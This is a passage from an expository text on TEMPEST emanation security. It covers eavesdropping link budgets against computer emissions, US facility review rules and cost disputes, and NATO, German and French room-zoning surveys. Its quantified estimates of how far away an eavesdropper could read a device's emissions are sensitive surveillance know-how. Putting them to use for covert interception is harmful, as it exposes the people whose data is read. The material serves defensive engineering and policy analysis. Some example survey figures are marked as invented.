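Most countries limit the radio interference that computers may cause. The international standard is CISPR 32, which replaced the CISPR 22 that Kuhn used. ETSI (2015), the European telecommunications standards body, compared the European versions of the two and found identical limits. Class B equipment, which is meant for homes, may produce up to 30 dBµV/m at 10 m between 30 and 230 MHz, and up to 37 dBµV/m from there to 1 GHz. Other equipment, called Class A, may produce 10 dB more. The published edition is IEC's *CISPR 32 Consolidated version* (2019). Voting on a third edition closed in February 2026, and the European draft, CENELEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment* (2025), is due to be published in June 2027.

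Suppose a Class B device emits data-bearing pulses exactly at the limit around 200 MHz, and Kuhn's eavesdropper is 20 m away at a quiet site. The antenna group would have to be about 2.3 m wide at this frequency, which would fit in a large van. The limit applies to a receiver with a bandwidth of 120 kHz, so the first step is to convert the limit to a bandwidth of 50 MHz. For sharp pulses, that adds 20 × log₁₀ (50 ÷ 0.12), or 52 dB.

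| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Class B limit at 10 m, 120 kHz bandwidth | | 30 dBµV/m |
| Widen the bandwidth to 50 MHz | +52 dB | 82 dBµV/m |
| Convert from 10 m to 1 m | +20 dB | 102 dBµV/m |
| Move the eavesdropper to 20 m | −26 dB | 76 dBµV/m |
| Pass through the wall | −5 dB | 71 dBµV/m |
| Add the antenna gain | +16 dB | 87 dBµV/m |
| Average 32 frames | +15 dB | 102 dBµV/m |
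| Subtract the background noise | −27 dBµV/m | 75 dB |
| Subtract the receiver noise | −10 dB | 65 dB |

Text becomes readable at an S/N of about 10 dB, so the eavesdropper could read this device with 55 dB to spare. The device's emissions would have to be 65 dB weaker, or about 1/1,800 of the field strength, to reduce the S/N to 0 dB. Kuhn's own comparison gives 61 dB because he assumed the eavesdropper was 30 m away.

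He concluded that a shielded room with 60 dB of attenuation should adequately protect ordinary Class B equipment. If the eavesdropper can get within 0.3 m of the room instead of 30 m, the distance rule adds 40 dB to the attenuation needed, for a total of 100 dB. This matches NSA's published specification for shielded enclosures, which suggests but does not establish that NSA chose its figure this way. The distance rule does not apply below about 160 MHz, because 0.3 m is in the near field at those frequencies.

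### How the answer changes

Each line of the next table changes one assumption in the example. The S/N is also the reduction needed to reach 0 dB.

| Changed assumption | S/N |
|---|---|
| None | 65 dB |
| No averaging | 50 dB |
| Averaging of 1,024 frames | 80 dB |
| No wall | 70 dB |
| A wall that costs 25 dB | 45 dB |
| Typical city noise | About 61 dB |
| Eavesdropper at 100 m | 51 dB |
| Class A device | 75 dB |

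Wall loss is the hardest of these values to choose without measuring the building. Kuhn found a range of 5 to 45 dB for whole buildings at frequencies near those in the example, and used a value from the bottom of that range. Gabrielson gives a loss of zero below 300 MHz for brick, block and unreinforced concrete, and an average of 20 dB for a building with grounded steel girders. But the concrete wall in Bari and colleagues' test weakened the signal by 20 to 30 dB. Because these figures vary so widely, an engineer who has not measured the wall should not count on more than 5 dB of loss.

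City noise helps the defender less than it seems to. ITU's *Radio noise* (2021), a reference compiled by the UN's telecommunications agency and since replaced by ITU's *Radio noise* (2024), gives typical outdoor noise as

noise in dB above thermal noise = c − d × log₁₀ (frequency in MHz).

Thermal noise is the unavoidable noise from the random motion of electrons. For a city, c is 76.8 and d is 27.7, so at 200 MHz the background noise is 13 dB above the thermal level. At a quiet site it is close to the thermal level. Kuhn allowed 10 dB for the difference between city and rural sites, and reasoned that a city device was as safe from an eavesdropper at 10 m as a rural one was at 30 m.

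However, his formula adds the receiver's noise in decibels to the background noise, which is correct only when the background is near the thermal level. Otherwise, under the ITU method, the engineer must convert both figures to plain ratios, add them and subtract one. In the city, the background is about 20 times the thermal level and the receiver's noise factor is 10, so the total is 29, or a little under 15 dB. At the quiet site, the total is 10, or 10 dB. The city adds less than 5 dB to the total because the receiver already produces much of the noise.

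Noise also varies with time and place. When the ITU's figures for both kinds of variation are combined, about one city measurement in ten would be at least 11 dB below the typical level. An eavesdropper who waits for a quiet hour at a quiet spot would be at almost no disadvantage in a city.

Even with the thicker wall, typical city noise and no averaging, the device at the limit would give an S/N of about 26 dB. But real equipment usually emits much less. The calculation assumes that the pulses reach the limit across the whole 50 MHz, while a device may come close to it at only a few frequencies. Its highest reading may also come from a steady clock tone, which carries no data and does not get stronger when the receiver's bandwidth is wider.

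Kuhn measured displays with peak emissions 33 to 47 dB below the Class B limit. In a 50 MHz band, the limit allows about 0.5 milliwatts, while the displays, which he had clearly read in earlier demonstrations, peaked at 10 to 240 nanowatts. These figures are the power that a source radiating equally in all directions would need to produce the same field. In the example, such displays would give an S/N of 18 to 32 dB, which is still readable. Behind a wall that weakens the signal by 25 dB, the S/N would be −2 to 12 dB, and only the strongest emissions would be readable. An engineer who knows only that a device passed the interference test therefore needs the 65 dB reduction. Measuring the device itself may show that much less is enough.

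### Why interference limits do not protect secrets

The stated aim of IEC's *CISPR 32:2015* (2015) is to protect the radio spectrum so that radio services can operate as intended. Broadcasters try to provide a field of at least 50 to 60 dBµV/m across their main reception area. The committee set its limits about 20 dB lower, so that a computer 10 m from a radio or television would not noticeably spoil the program. An eavesdropper, however, tries to detect the computer's signal above the background noise, and that noise can be far weaker than a broadcast. He can also choose a frequency that no station is using and filter out strong signals nearby.

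The test receiver uses a quasi-peak detector, which responds to a pulse within about a millisecond and then takes about half a second to fall back. Its reading approximates how annoying a disturbance would be to someone listening to the radio or watching television, so strong pulses count for little if they are rare, even though they can still carry data.

An interference test also doesn't establish whether an emission is related to the data. A noisy power supply can fail the test even though its emissions reveal nothing, while a faint copy of the screen can pass. TEMPEST testers look for that relationship. Cryptome (1999), an online archive, published a heavily redacted US test standard from 1992. Under that standard, the tester compares the known RED signal inside the equipment with the signal that the receiver detects and reports any correlation. NSA withheld the emission limits.

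Stricter civilian labels and military interference standards still allow stronger emissions than Kuhn's proposal. The "low radiation" label on 1990s monitors was meant to protect users' health and covered fields below 400 kHz, but video signals leak mostly above 3 MHz. The US military interference standard of 1999 was 24 dB stricter than Class B for sharp pulses at 100 MHz, but still 37 dB looser than Kuhn's proposal.

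His limit is also hard to verify. Measured with a bandwidth of 5 MHz, it is 21 dBµV/m at 1 m, which was the noise floor of the laboratory spectrum analyzer he considered when used with an ordinary antenna. Interference laboratories can work on an open field, but a test at this level needs a shielded chamber lined with absorbing material. For a display, testers can improve the measurement by averaging, as an eavesdropper would. If all 1,024 lines of the test picture are identical, averaging the lines as well as 1,024 frames gives a total gain of 60 dB.

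## Deciding whether a facility needs protection

Kuhn's formula assumes an eavesdropper at a chosen distance. Someone must judge whether an eavesdropper could get that close, and whether the information justifies the cost of stopping him. In the US government, this is mainly the job of the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), a specialist who decides which countermeasures a facility needs.

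Two national documents govern the decision: CNSSP 300, the policy on controlling compromising emanations, and CNSSI 7000, the instruction on countermeasures for facilities. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for government systems that handle classified information, issued both in 2004 and later amended them. CNSSI 7000 is secret, but a heavily redacted copy of its 1993 forerunner, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities*, is public. The committee issued it under its earlier name, NSTISSC. Air Force manuals from 1998 to 2007 and a Defense Department checklist from June 2026 describe much of the procedure. Most of the conditions that trigger a review inside the United States remain secret.

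### From the first question to the review

When Defense Department inspectors visit a site, they use a checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026). They first check the classification of the information and the location of the site. Every site outside the continental United States has to consider TEMPEST, as do "select" sites inside it, which the checklist does not identify. Where the requirement applies, the inspector asks to see an assessment by a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) and checks that the site has implemented any required countermeasures.

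A site can pass this inspection without countermeasures if someone has considered the risk and recorded the result. A regional command may make and record this assessment for all its units. For units in the field, the CTTA may agree that countermeasures are not feasible.

NSTISSC took the same view in 1993, writing that a required review did not necessarily imply a need for countermeasures. If the CTTA found a need, he had to recommend the most cost-effective way to contain the emanations, and an official chosen by the agency head made the decision. The only domestic condition legible in the public copy is that the site processes Top Secret information, and much of the sentence introducing that condition is redacted.

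The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (2007) gives the fullest public account of the steps. It required anyone planning to process classified information to contact the base's information assurance office before choosing a room, designing the building or buying equipment. The office made a desk assessment of whether the threat justified a full review. If it did, the office examined the facility and drew up a list of countermeasures, which the CTTA had to validate. The user then installed them, and the office inspected and certified the result. Processing classified information without completing these steps or obtaining a waiver was a reportable security incident. The office checked the equipment, location and classification level every year and repeated the assessment every three years.

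The review itself covered at least six factors, which the Air Force took almost word for word from the 1993 instruction for U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001):

| Factor | What the reviewer considers |
|---|---|
| Location | Nearby premises of countries on a classified list, or of others that could pose a technical threat |
| Volume | Pages, messages or screens processed at each classification level |
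| Sensitivity | Whether the material, such as nuclear weapons data or war plans, would make the site a target |
| Perishability | Whether the information keeps its value for years or only for a short time |
| Physical control | Guards, badges, parking, and supervision of cleaners and telephone repairers |
| Equipment | Known emissions of the equipment, and any earlier tests at the site |

None of the public documents assigns weights to these factors or sets a passing score, so two CTTAs could review the same building and reach different conclusions.

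### How far the inspectable space extends

The countermeasures have to keep compromising emanations within the inspectable space. This is the space around the equipment where an eavesdropper could not practically work, or where the government has legal authority to find and remove him. It extends up and down as well as sideways, so an office on the floor above matters as much as one next door. The Air Force credited a concrete floor poured on a steel pan with about 20 dB of attenuation.

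In 2001, the U.S. Air Force told its reviewers to judge what is practical by imagining that they managed a spy and asking whether they would risk losing him on the job. The spy is a trained specialist with three to five years of experience and an expensive collection of ordinary receivers, recorders and other instruments. On a military base, the manager would almost certainly not take the risk, because the spy would have to get very close and might be caught. The Air Force thought that even exposed places outside the fence might count as inspectable space, since a spy would not want to be seen there.

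That last step is less convincing, because nobody challenged van Eck's van in London and Kuhn's antennas would fit behind a window. An open field beside a runway may well deter an eavesdropper, but a busy street or a rented office probably would not.

Legal authority to search for and remove an eavesdropper is simpler to establish. The US government has it on any of its bases at home. On a base under foreign control, an area counts as under US authority only if US personnel can enter it at less than an hour's notice. The Air Force did not explain why it chose one hour, but with much more warning an eavesdropper could easily pack up and leave.

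The base's office drew the boundary of the inspectable space on a map and the CTTA validated it, except at certain intelligence facilities, where the Defense Intelligence Agency set the boundary. If the space later grew or shrank, the office had to repeat every review that relied on the map. For conducted signals, the reviewer also checked whether anyone could reach the pipes, ducts and cables that left the equipment area. If the whole building stood inside the inspectable space, its water pipes and heating ducts were usually out of an eavesdropper's reach.

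### Leaving out a countermeasure

The Air Force reviewer compared the size of the inspectable space with the equipment's emissions, and each combination led to a list of required and optional countermeasures. He was supposed to look for reasons to leave out the required ones, such as the cost to an opponent, the risk of discovery or the effect on the unit's work. If he left one out, he had to explain why in writing, but he did not need a waiver because the Air Force still considered the protection requirement met. He could add an optional countermeasure only if he identified a threat that justified it. He also entered the estimated cost of each countermeasure on the form.

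A site that needed a countermeasure but did not have it could seek a waiver. Under the 2007 rules, a temporary waiver lasted a year and could be renewed twice, but only if the user was actively trying to fix the problem. After three years, the system lost its interim approval to operate. Only a CTTA could grant a permanent waiver. Acceptable grounds included a very small amount of classified information, a low classification level, disproportionate cost or physical impossibility. A permanent waiver had no expiry date, but it lapsed if anyone moved the equipment.

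The U.S. Air Force wrote in the same rules that nobody could accept any more risk, because the national committee had already accepted some when it set the minimum requirements. That is hard to reconcile with these waivers, since a permanent waiver granted because of cost does accept more risk. In practice, the rules left that decision to the CTTA, which may be why the qualifications were strict. A CTTA needed three continuous years of technical experience, including at least one year assessing working facilities, and training on the threat. The Air Force allowed no exceptions to either requirement.

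### One site abroad and one on a domestic base

In 1962, an officer at a small cipher center in Japan found a hidden antenna at a hospital about 100 feet (30 m) away. According to NSA, the Japanese government controlled the hospital. The officer could walk past the building on his inspections, but this did not give him the authority to search it. Under the later Air Force test, the inspectable space would therefore have ended before the hospital.

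Suppose the same center, with the same equipment, stood in the middle of a large US base, 300 m from the fence.

| | Center in Japan | Center on a US base |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have to consider TEMPEST? | Yes, like every site abroad | Depends on its location and classification |
| Inspectable space | Less than 30 m toward the hospital | About 300 m |
| Who could work just outside it? | Anyone the hospital admits | Anyone who can reach the fence |
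| Cables and pipes | Probably leave US control within a short distance | May run for hundreds of meters inside the fence |
| Likely result | Quieter equipment, shielding or both | Perhaps ordinary equipment with careful wiring |

In open space, the field at the fence would be at least 20 dB weaker than at the hospital. The last row is an inference, because the national rules that determine the result are secret.

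The advantage comes from the base, not merely from being in the United States. A contractor who rents one floor of an office building in an American city may have a stranger on the other side of the wall, much as the center in Japan did. The public documents do not settle how much of such a building counts as inspectable space.

New Zealand makes a similar distinction between home and abroad. Its current rules are published in *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of a manual from the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). An agency that sends a system abroad to handle information classified Confidential or above must ask the bureau for help with a threat assessment. For less sensitive systems, the bureau only recommends one. At home, the assessment is mandatory if there is a radio transmitter in or near a facility that handles classified information, because a transmitter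 can pick up a stray signal and send it out again at much higher power.

The GCSB also states that not all equipment in a secure facility in New Zealand needs TEMPEST testing. But it insists on good cabling from the start, because cables are expensive to replace if the threat later increases. The New Zealand system should produce more consistent decisions than the US one, because all New Zealand agencies go to the same bureau for advice, while US departments appoint their own CTTAs. However, the bureau's detailed assessment method is classified too.

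### The dispute over proportion

The American emphasis on cost followed years of complaints about waste. In the Department of Defense's *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (December 1984), a deputy under secretary wrote that TEMPEST costs at contractors' plants were rising dramatically and that many countermeasures went far beyond national policy. He ruled out countermeasures for Confidential information and allowed them for Secret information only if there was a "clear and compelling requirement" and an accredited specialist found them necessary.

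Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), visited 23 Defense Department sites and 23 contractors. GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986) reported that the military was wasting money and missing risks, largely because it often skipped the evaluation. At four Air Force sites, officers required TEMPEST-approved equipment for all classified work without checking whether it was necessary. The Air Force estimated that this protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources told GAO that it could more than double it. The department had no separate budget line for TEMPEST, but a defense review panel put total spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

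An evaluation could save a lot of money. One contractor had planned two shielded enclosures but saved an estimated $800,000 by using cheaper countermeasures that were still effective. Another contractor objected when an Air Force office ordered an enclosure that would have cost at least $500,000. A specialist then found that countermeasures costing about $90,000 would be enough.

Other sites had too little oversight. Air Force auditors had looked at 214 contractor systems and found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection. Many military offices assumed that the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors, would decide what protection was necessary, but the service had neither that responsibility nor enough trained staff. GAO did not examine sites abroad or the protection of sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly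 held intelligence, so little can be concluded from its findings about the places where the threat was probably greatest.

Defense officials generally agreed with the recommendations and said the program was already improving. NSA objected to publication, calling the contents "extremely sensitive", but declined to classify them. GAO replied that the information was readily available from unclassified sources.

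The Department of Defense issued a new directive in February 1990 that required an evaluation before countermeasures above a certain cost. However, it refused to put one office in charge of contractors, so inconsistent requirements and unnecessary costs could continue, according to GAO's follow-up page for *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986).

In 1994 the Joint Security Commission made a broader criticism after reviewing security practices across the defense and intelligence agencies. Its chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, available online from FAS, called strict TEMPEST rules inside the United States "a prime example of a security excess". At one aerospace company, two secret US programs had insisted on protection from each other's emanations, which helped double the cost of a renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million. After a 1991 report by the CIA's inspector general,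 the intelligence agencies had reviewed their domestic requirements. The review suggested that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars guarding against a weakness that opponents were very unlikely to exploit.

The commission argued that intercepting emissions is difficult. An eavesdropper needs considerable skill and time and has to work close to the target, in a country where the authorities may catch him. Most known losses of classified information had come from insiders, who don't need to intercept emissions. The commission recommended that agencies use domestic countermeasures only in response to specific threat data and with the approval of the department's most senior official.

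Some agencies disagreed, arguing that the countermeasures themselves discouraged attempts and that advances in technology would make equipment more vulnerable. The first argument is almost impossible to test, but the second has proved fairly accurate, given cheap memory, software radios and the neural network of Fernández and colleagues. However, most of the published experiments needed an antenna within about 10 m, which supports the commission's point about the need to get close.

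The commission had less support for writing of "the absence of a domestic threat" than for calling the threat "minimal". A receiver in a neighboring building leaves no trace on the target, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there is no threat. But that uncertainty could be used to argue for any amount of spending, so it cannot justify protecting every domestic site.

Later practice fell between the two positions. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (1998) admitted that the service's earlier rules had required protection "far beyond the needs of the average user" and told units to match their countermeasures to the threat. It did not adopt the commission's demand for approval at the top of the department. The 2026 checklist still applies to selected domestic sites.

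### The Congressional Research Service memo

The dispute returned to Congress in 2026, this time over concern that the government was doing too little. On January 27, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) sent Senator Ron Wyden a memo on TEMPEST that drew only on public sources. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published the memo in March.

CRS found no information about uniform TEMPEST policies across the federal government. It found a national policy from 1981 and references in Defense and Energy Department rules, but could not tell how far the departments had put them into practice. It also thought the program had focused on cryptographic equipment more than on ordinary computers.

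The Defense Department's checklist cites CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000, but the CRS memo mentions neither, which suggests that CRS missed the main documents. The 1993 predecessor of CNSSI 7000 applied to all federal departments and agencies and their contractors. The Air Force's 2007 instruction implemented CNSSP 300 and applied to all types of information systems.

Other rules are similar. STIG Viewer's *ECTC 1*, an older Defense Department control, required protection under Directive 5200.19, which has the same number as the directive McNamara signed in 1964. For contractors, the checklist cites part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which covers companies with access to classified information. An earlier version, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *TEMPEST Countermeasures*, cited the Defense Department's old manual for contractors instead. A standard contract clause, *Protection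 Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), lets the government require equipment that meets the national TEMPEST test standard. The defense acquisition regulation requires the office that needs the equipment to specify the protection.

A national policy for classified systems therefore exists, but it sets a common procedure and leaves the result to each department. The Joint Security Commission had pointed out this weakness, noting that CTTAs had to keep records but there was no standard to measure a facility against. CRS was also right that outsiders cannot tell whether departments comply, because the current instruction is secret.

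CRS reached a similar judgment of the threat to the commission's, reasoning that ordinary hacking works so well that attackers rarely need to collect stray signals. This argument is persuasive for computers connected to the internet, but less so for the isolated networks on which governments often keep classified information. An attacker who cannot reach such a network remotely has to use another method, such as recruiting an insider, planting a device or collecting the equipment's emanations.

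CRS added that a foreign intelligence service might sometimes prefer to collect emanations because passive collection avoids detection. According to the memo, the service would not have to put malware on the device or place a sensor nearby. The memo is correct about malware but usually wrong about the sensor, because the eavesdropper still needs a receiver within range. He therefore risks being discovered at his listening post, and the inspectable space is meant to increase that risk.

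The memo also suggests that cloud computing incidentally provides some protection, because data centers stand apart from other buildings and run many machines at once. The distance helps and will matter for AI companies, but the number of machines is less reassuring, for the same reasons that the old ten-teletype rule was weak.

On March 4 Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, for a new investigation. *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, 2026) lists their five questions: how large the threat is to the government, companies and the public; how well the government protects its own information; what more the government could safely disclose; what it would cost manufacturers to build countermeasures into phones and computers; and whether Congress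 should require them to do so.

Most of these questions go beyond CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000, which cover national security systems and place no duty on the makers of consumer electronics. The hardest to answer from the public record is how well the government protects its own information, which GAO did not measure in 1986. As of early December 2026, GAO does not appear to have announced an investigation or published another report on TEMPEST.

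## Grading a building by zone

When a facility needs protection, NATO countries consider its rooms and equipment together. They grade a device by how little it emits, from Level A, the strictest, to Level C. They grade a room by how much its surroundings weaken a signal before an eavesdropper can receive it, starting with Zone 0, the most exposed. A room deep inside a guarded site can therefore hold equipment that would be unsafe beside a public street.

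Much of the public information comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national authority for TEMPEST. According to BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security*, a device's location and its emissions "belong inseparably together". The aim is to limit the signal that an eavesdropper could receive at the edge of the controlled area, which is similar to the American inspectable space. In decibels,

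signal at the boundary = device's emissions − attenuation between the device and the boundary.

If one room provides 20 dB more attenuation than another, a device in the first room can emit ten times the field strength without producing a stronger signal at the boundary.

BSI states a room's attenuation as a distance. A room counts as 100 m from the boundary if a signal from it reaches the boundary as weak as it would be after 100 m of open space. The boundary may be only 30 m away if the building provides the rest of the attenuation.

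### Levels, zones and distances

Public accounts usually match each equipment level with a zone and how close an eavesdropper could get. The trade site Test & Measurement Tips, for example, pairs Level A with Zone 0 and an eavesdropper 1 m away or in the next room. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* gives the German figures as distance ranges, and the equipment a room needs also depends on the classification of the information.

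| Room | Usual public account | BSI's range | German minimum for Secret | German minimum for Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | Level A, about 1 m | 8 to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 device |
| Zone 1 | Level B, about 20 m | 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| Zone 2 | Level C, about 100 m | 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| Zone 3 | No level given | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

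Both versions give 20 m and 100 m. The usual accounts give the near edge of each range, which is the relevant distance because a device has to be safe in the most exposed room its grade allows.

*Instruction interministérielle n° 300 relative à la protection contre les signaux compromettants* (2014), from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, supports the pairing of levels and zones. It defines "zone 1 equipment" as commercial equipment whose radiated electric field meets the Level B limits, and "zone 2 equipment" as commercial equipment whose field meets the Level C limits. In both cases, the laboratory has not tested the signals that leave along the cables.

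Germany uses similar names, but the public pages do not show that its device classes have the same limits as Levels B and C. BSI's *Glossary* explains only that a Zone 1 device may be used in Zones 1 to 3, and a Zone 2 device in Zones 2 and 3. BSI also approves laboratories separately for Level A tests and for tests under the national model. A Level B certificate from another country may therefore not be valid for a German Zone 1 room.

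The accounts conflict over Zone 0. None of the government pages confirms the figure of 1 m, and the German range starts at 8 m. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* requires an individual examination and decision if the controlled area extends less than 8 m from the device in any direction. The difference between 1 m and 8 m is 18 dB, which greatly affects any estimate of the secret Level A limits based on the distances. The two figures may describe different things. The 1 m figure could be the distance assumed in NATO's equipment test, and 8 m could be the closest distance at which Germany allows the standard procedure.

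Zone 3 is rare, and BSI gives a bunker and a shielded enclosure as examples. According to BSI, the requirements for a Zone 3 device are so low that many unmodified commercial products meet them, but each individual device still has to pass an emission test before it handles classified information.

Kuhn's figures suggest that both the low requirement and the test are reasonable. With no wall in the way, the displays he measured would give his eavesdropper an S/N of 23 to 37 dB at 20 m. At 1,000 m, the S/N would be 34 dB lower, or −11 to 3 dB, which is too low to read text. But a device exactly at the Class B interference limit would still give 36 dB at that distance. Meeting that civilian limit is therefore not enough, even in Zone 3.

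### The same number can mean different rooms

Countries also number their zones differently. The next table uses the ordinary distance rule to convert the published French thresholds from decibels into equivalent distances. The American figures come from Gabrielson's 2002 training slides. The older French figures come from *Recommendation nº400 Installation + Zoning* (1991), issued by SCSSI, then the French government's information security service.

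| Scale | Most exposed | Next | Next | Best protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0: 8 to 20 m | 1: 20 to 100 m | 2: 100 to 1,000 m | 3: over 1,000 m |
| United States, 2002 | A: under 20 m | B: 20 to 100 m | C: 100 to 1,300 m | D: beyond that |
| France, 2014 public method | X: under 20 m | Y: 20 to 200 m | Z: over 200 m | None |
| France, 1991 | 1: under 20 m | 2: 20 to 200 m | 3: 200 to 2,000 m | 4: over 2,000 m |

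All four scales have a boundary at 20 m, but they differ above that distance. A room with an equivalent distance of 150 m falls in Zone 2 in Germany and in the middle French category, Y. In a French document from 1991, Zone 1 is the most exposed kind of room. In ANSSI's current system, Zone 0 is the most exposed and Zone 2 the least. The American zone letters grade rooms, so Zone A is a poor location, whereas Level A is the quietest equipment.

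In Gabrielson's slides, walls can also substitute for distance. A room reaches Zone C with 20 m of open space and another 16 dB of attenuation, which is 2 dB more than the distance rule requires for 100 m. For Zone D, the slides list 100 m with either 20 dB or 36 dB. The second is probably a misprint for 20 m with 36 dB, which is equivalent to about 1,260 m and so fits Zone C's 1,300 m limit.

NATO's zoning procedure is SDIP-28, the successor to AMSG 799B. ANSSI lists a version from December 2009 marked NATO RESTRICTED, the alliance's lowest classification. The equipment limits in SDIP-27 are classified higher, at NATO CONFIDENTIAL. The European Union's zoning guideline, IASG 7-02, and the French directive for classified systems, number 495, are restricted too. Alcaras and Gaeng (2024) note in *Electromagnetic spying* that the French, NATO and EU standards all have separate parts for equipment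 tests, zoning and installation.

Outsiders therefore know the outline of NATO's system, but not its exact thresholds, where measurements must be taken or how borderline results are handled. The distances above may not match the text of SDIP-28.

### How a survey works

The most detailed public procedure is in an annex to the French instruction. ANSSI wrote it for sensitive information below the classified levels. SCSSI had published nearly the same procedure in 1991 for classified information, so the restricted French version may well be similar.

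The site's security authority first sets the boundary, because every later result depends on it. Where one organization has a property to itself, the boundary may be the fence. If there is no fence, BSI uses the building's outer walls.

The survey team then takes a reference measurement in open space. It places a transmitting antenna and a receiving antenna 20 m apart, each 1 m above the ground. A signal generator feeds the transmitter, and a spectrum analyzer records the level received at each frequency from 10 MHz to 1 GHz.

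Next, the team moves the transmitting antenna to the place where the equipment will stand and the receiving antenna to the boundary opposite. It keeps the transmitter power, cable lengths and receiver gain the same, so that any change in level comes from the building and the distance. For each frequency, it calculates

relative attenuation in dB = reference level − level at the boundary.

The equivalent distance is then

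20 m × 10^(relative attenuation ÷ 20).

A result of 0 dB corresponds to 20 m, 14 dB to 100 m and 34 dB to 1,000 m. A negative result means the room is more exposed than a spot in open ground 20 m from the boundary.

The team repeats the measurement in other directions and from other parts of the building. ANSSI's example is a fenced building with a computer center, a communications center and offices. The plan marks 20 measuring points inside and outside. SCSSI advised choosing points that would reveal the weakest path, considering windows, doors and thin walls. Because field strength varies so much within a building, a single reading could easily miss that path.

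Grading a room by its weakest direction and weakest frequency would be safest. The French rule is more lenient about frequency and gives a room a grade if at least 90% of the frequency points meet the criterion. This prevents one odd reading from deciding the result, but an eavesdropper can choose which frequency to monitor. If the room is weak at a multiple of a screen's pixel rate, for example, good readings at other frequencies do not help.

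It is also unclear whether the 90% applies to each direction separately or to all the readings together. If a team took equal numbers of readings along 12 paths and pooled them, the room could pass even if every reading on one path failed, because 11 out of 12 readings, or 92%, could still meet the criterion. To find the weakest side, an engineer has to apply the rule to each path separately.

The survey measures only radiated signals, and it does not cover low-frequency magnetic fields or signals above 1 GHz. ANSSI and BSI treat signals carried by pipes and cables as a separate problem, so a room with a good grade may still leak signals through them. Where something outside the organization's control is too close for a useful survey, ANSSI requires a shielded enclosure.

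### Two rooms in one building

Suppose an organization occupies a whole building and controls the land between the street and a rear fence 70 m away. It is considering two rooms for the same equipment. One has a window facing the street, 10 m from the boundary. The other is in the core of the building, 40 m from the street and 30 m from the rear fence. Both rooms are much better protected in every other direction.

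All the measurements in this table are invented. They are attenuations relative to the 20 m reference.

| Room and direction | Distance to boundary | Lowest reading | Level that 90% of frequencies reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street room, toward the street | 10 m | −6 dB | −5 dB |
| Street room, toward the rear fence | 60 m | 15 dB | 18 dB |
| Core room, toward the street | 40 m | 17 dB | 20 dB |
| Core room, toward the rear fence | 30 m | 11 dB | 15 dB |

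The first room's grade depends on the street side, because an eavesdropper can stand there regardless of the 18 dB toward the rear fence. The lowest reading on the street side is −6 dB, which is what 10 m of open space would give, so the wall and window provide no attenuation at that frequency. Under the 90% rule, the room has an equivalent distance of 11 m and falls in Zone 0. On the German scale, it needs Level A equipment for Secret information, or a Zone 1 device for Confidential.

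The core room is weakest toward the rear, where its 15 dB is equivalent to 112 m and puts it in Zone 2. The organization could use a Zone 2 device there for Secret information, or a Zone 3 device for Confidential. The weakest sides of the two rooms differ by 20 dB, so a device in the core room could emit ten times the field strength of one in the other room and produce the same signal at the boundary.

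This result depends on the rules chosen for the survey. Grading the core room by its lowest reading, 11 dB, gives an equivalent distance of only 71 m and drops it to Zone 1. The public French thresholds put its 15 dB in the middle category, because the best category starts at 20 dB. An engineer with a result this close to a limit should probably choose the quieter equipment.

A better room can reduce costs substantially because it allows a wide choice of ordinary products. BSI's *Liste abstrahlgeprüfter Produkte nach dem Nationalen Zonenmodell* (2020) includes a Supermicro computer with a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti gaming graphics card, approved for Zone 2 as part of a complete workstation. It also lists many standard office computers from Dell, HP and Fujitsu for Zone 1.

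### What changes the grade

The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, starting from the readings under the 90% rule. The effects of the glass and the metal mesh are invented. The effect of moving the fence follows from the distance rule, but a real site would need a new measurement.

| Change | Weakest side afterwards | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The rear fence moves from 30 m to 20 m from the core room | 11.5 dB (75 m) | Zone 2 becomes Zone 1 |
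| Glass replaces a reinforced wall behind the core room, a loss of 8 dB | 7 dB (45 m) | Zone 2 becomes Zone 1 |
| Metal mesh covers the street room's window and outer wall, a gain of 10 dB | 5 dB (36 m) | Zone 0 becomes Zone 1 |
| A tenant moves in above the core room | Boundary about 3 m away | Individual decision |
| A new heating pipe runs from the core room to the street | 15 dB, unchanged | Zone 2 for radiated signals only |

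Moving a fence outward improves the grade only if the organization can control the extra land. In 1991 SCSSI recommended a security zone of 100 m around the equipment. ANSSI now warns that a larger zone is harder to control, since the organization has to supervise every person and vehicle inside it. On a large site, ANSSI prefers a smaller marked area around the building with at least 20 m of clear ground.

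The effect of a window or wall depends on the frequency and on the gaps in the metal. Gabrielson, in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, estimates the attenuation of a metal structure with openings of width d from

cut-off frequency = speed of light ÷ 2d

attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (cut-off frequency ÷ signal frequency).

Above the cut-off frequency, the structure does not weaken signals. A window 1.5 m wide in a metal-clad wall has a cut-off of 100 MHz. It would weaken a 10 MHz signal by 20 dB but let through a signal at 148.5 MHz, the pixel rate of a common screen. He suggests laminating a metal mesh between the panes or coating the glass with a conductive layer. Both are expensive, and he advises against them unless other shielding inside the building is ineffective.

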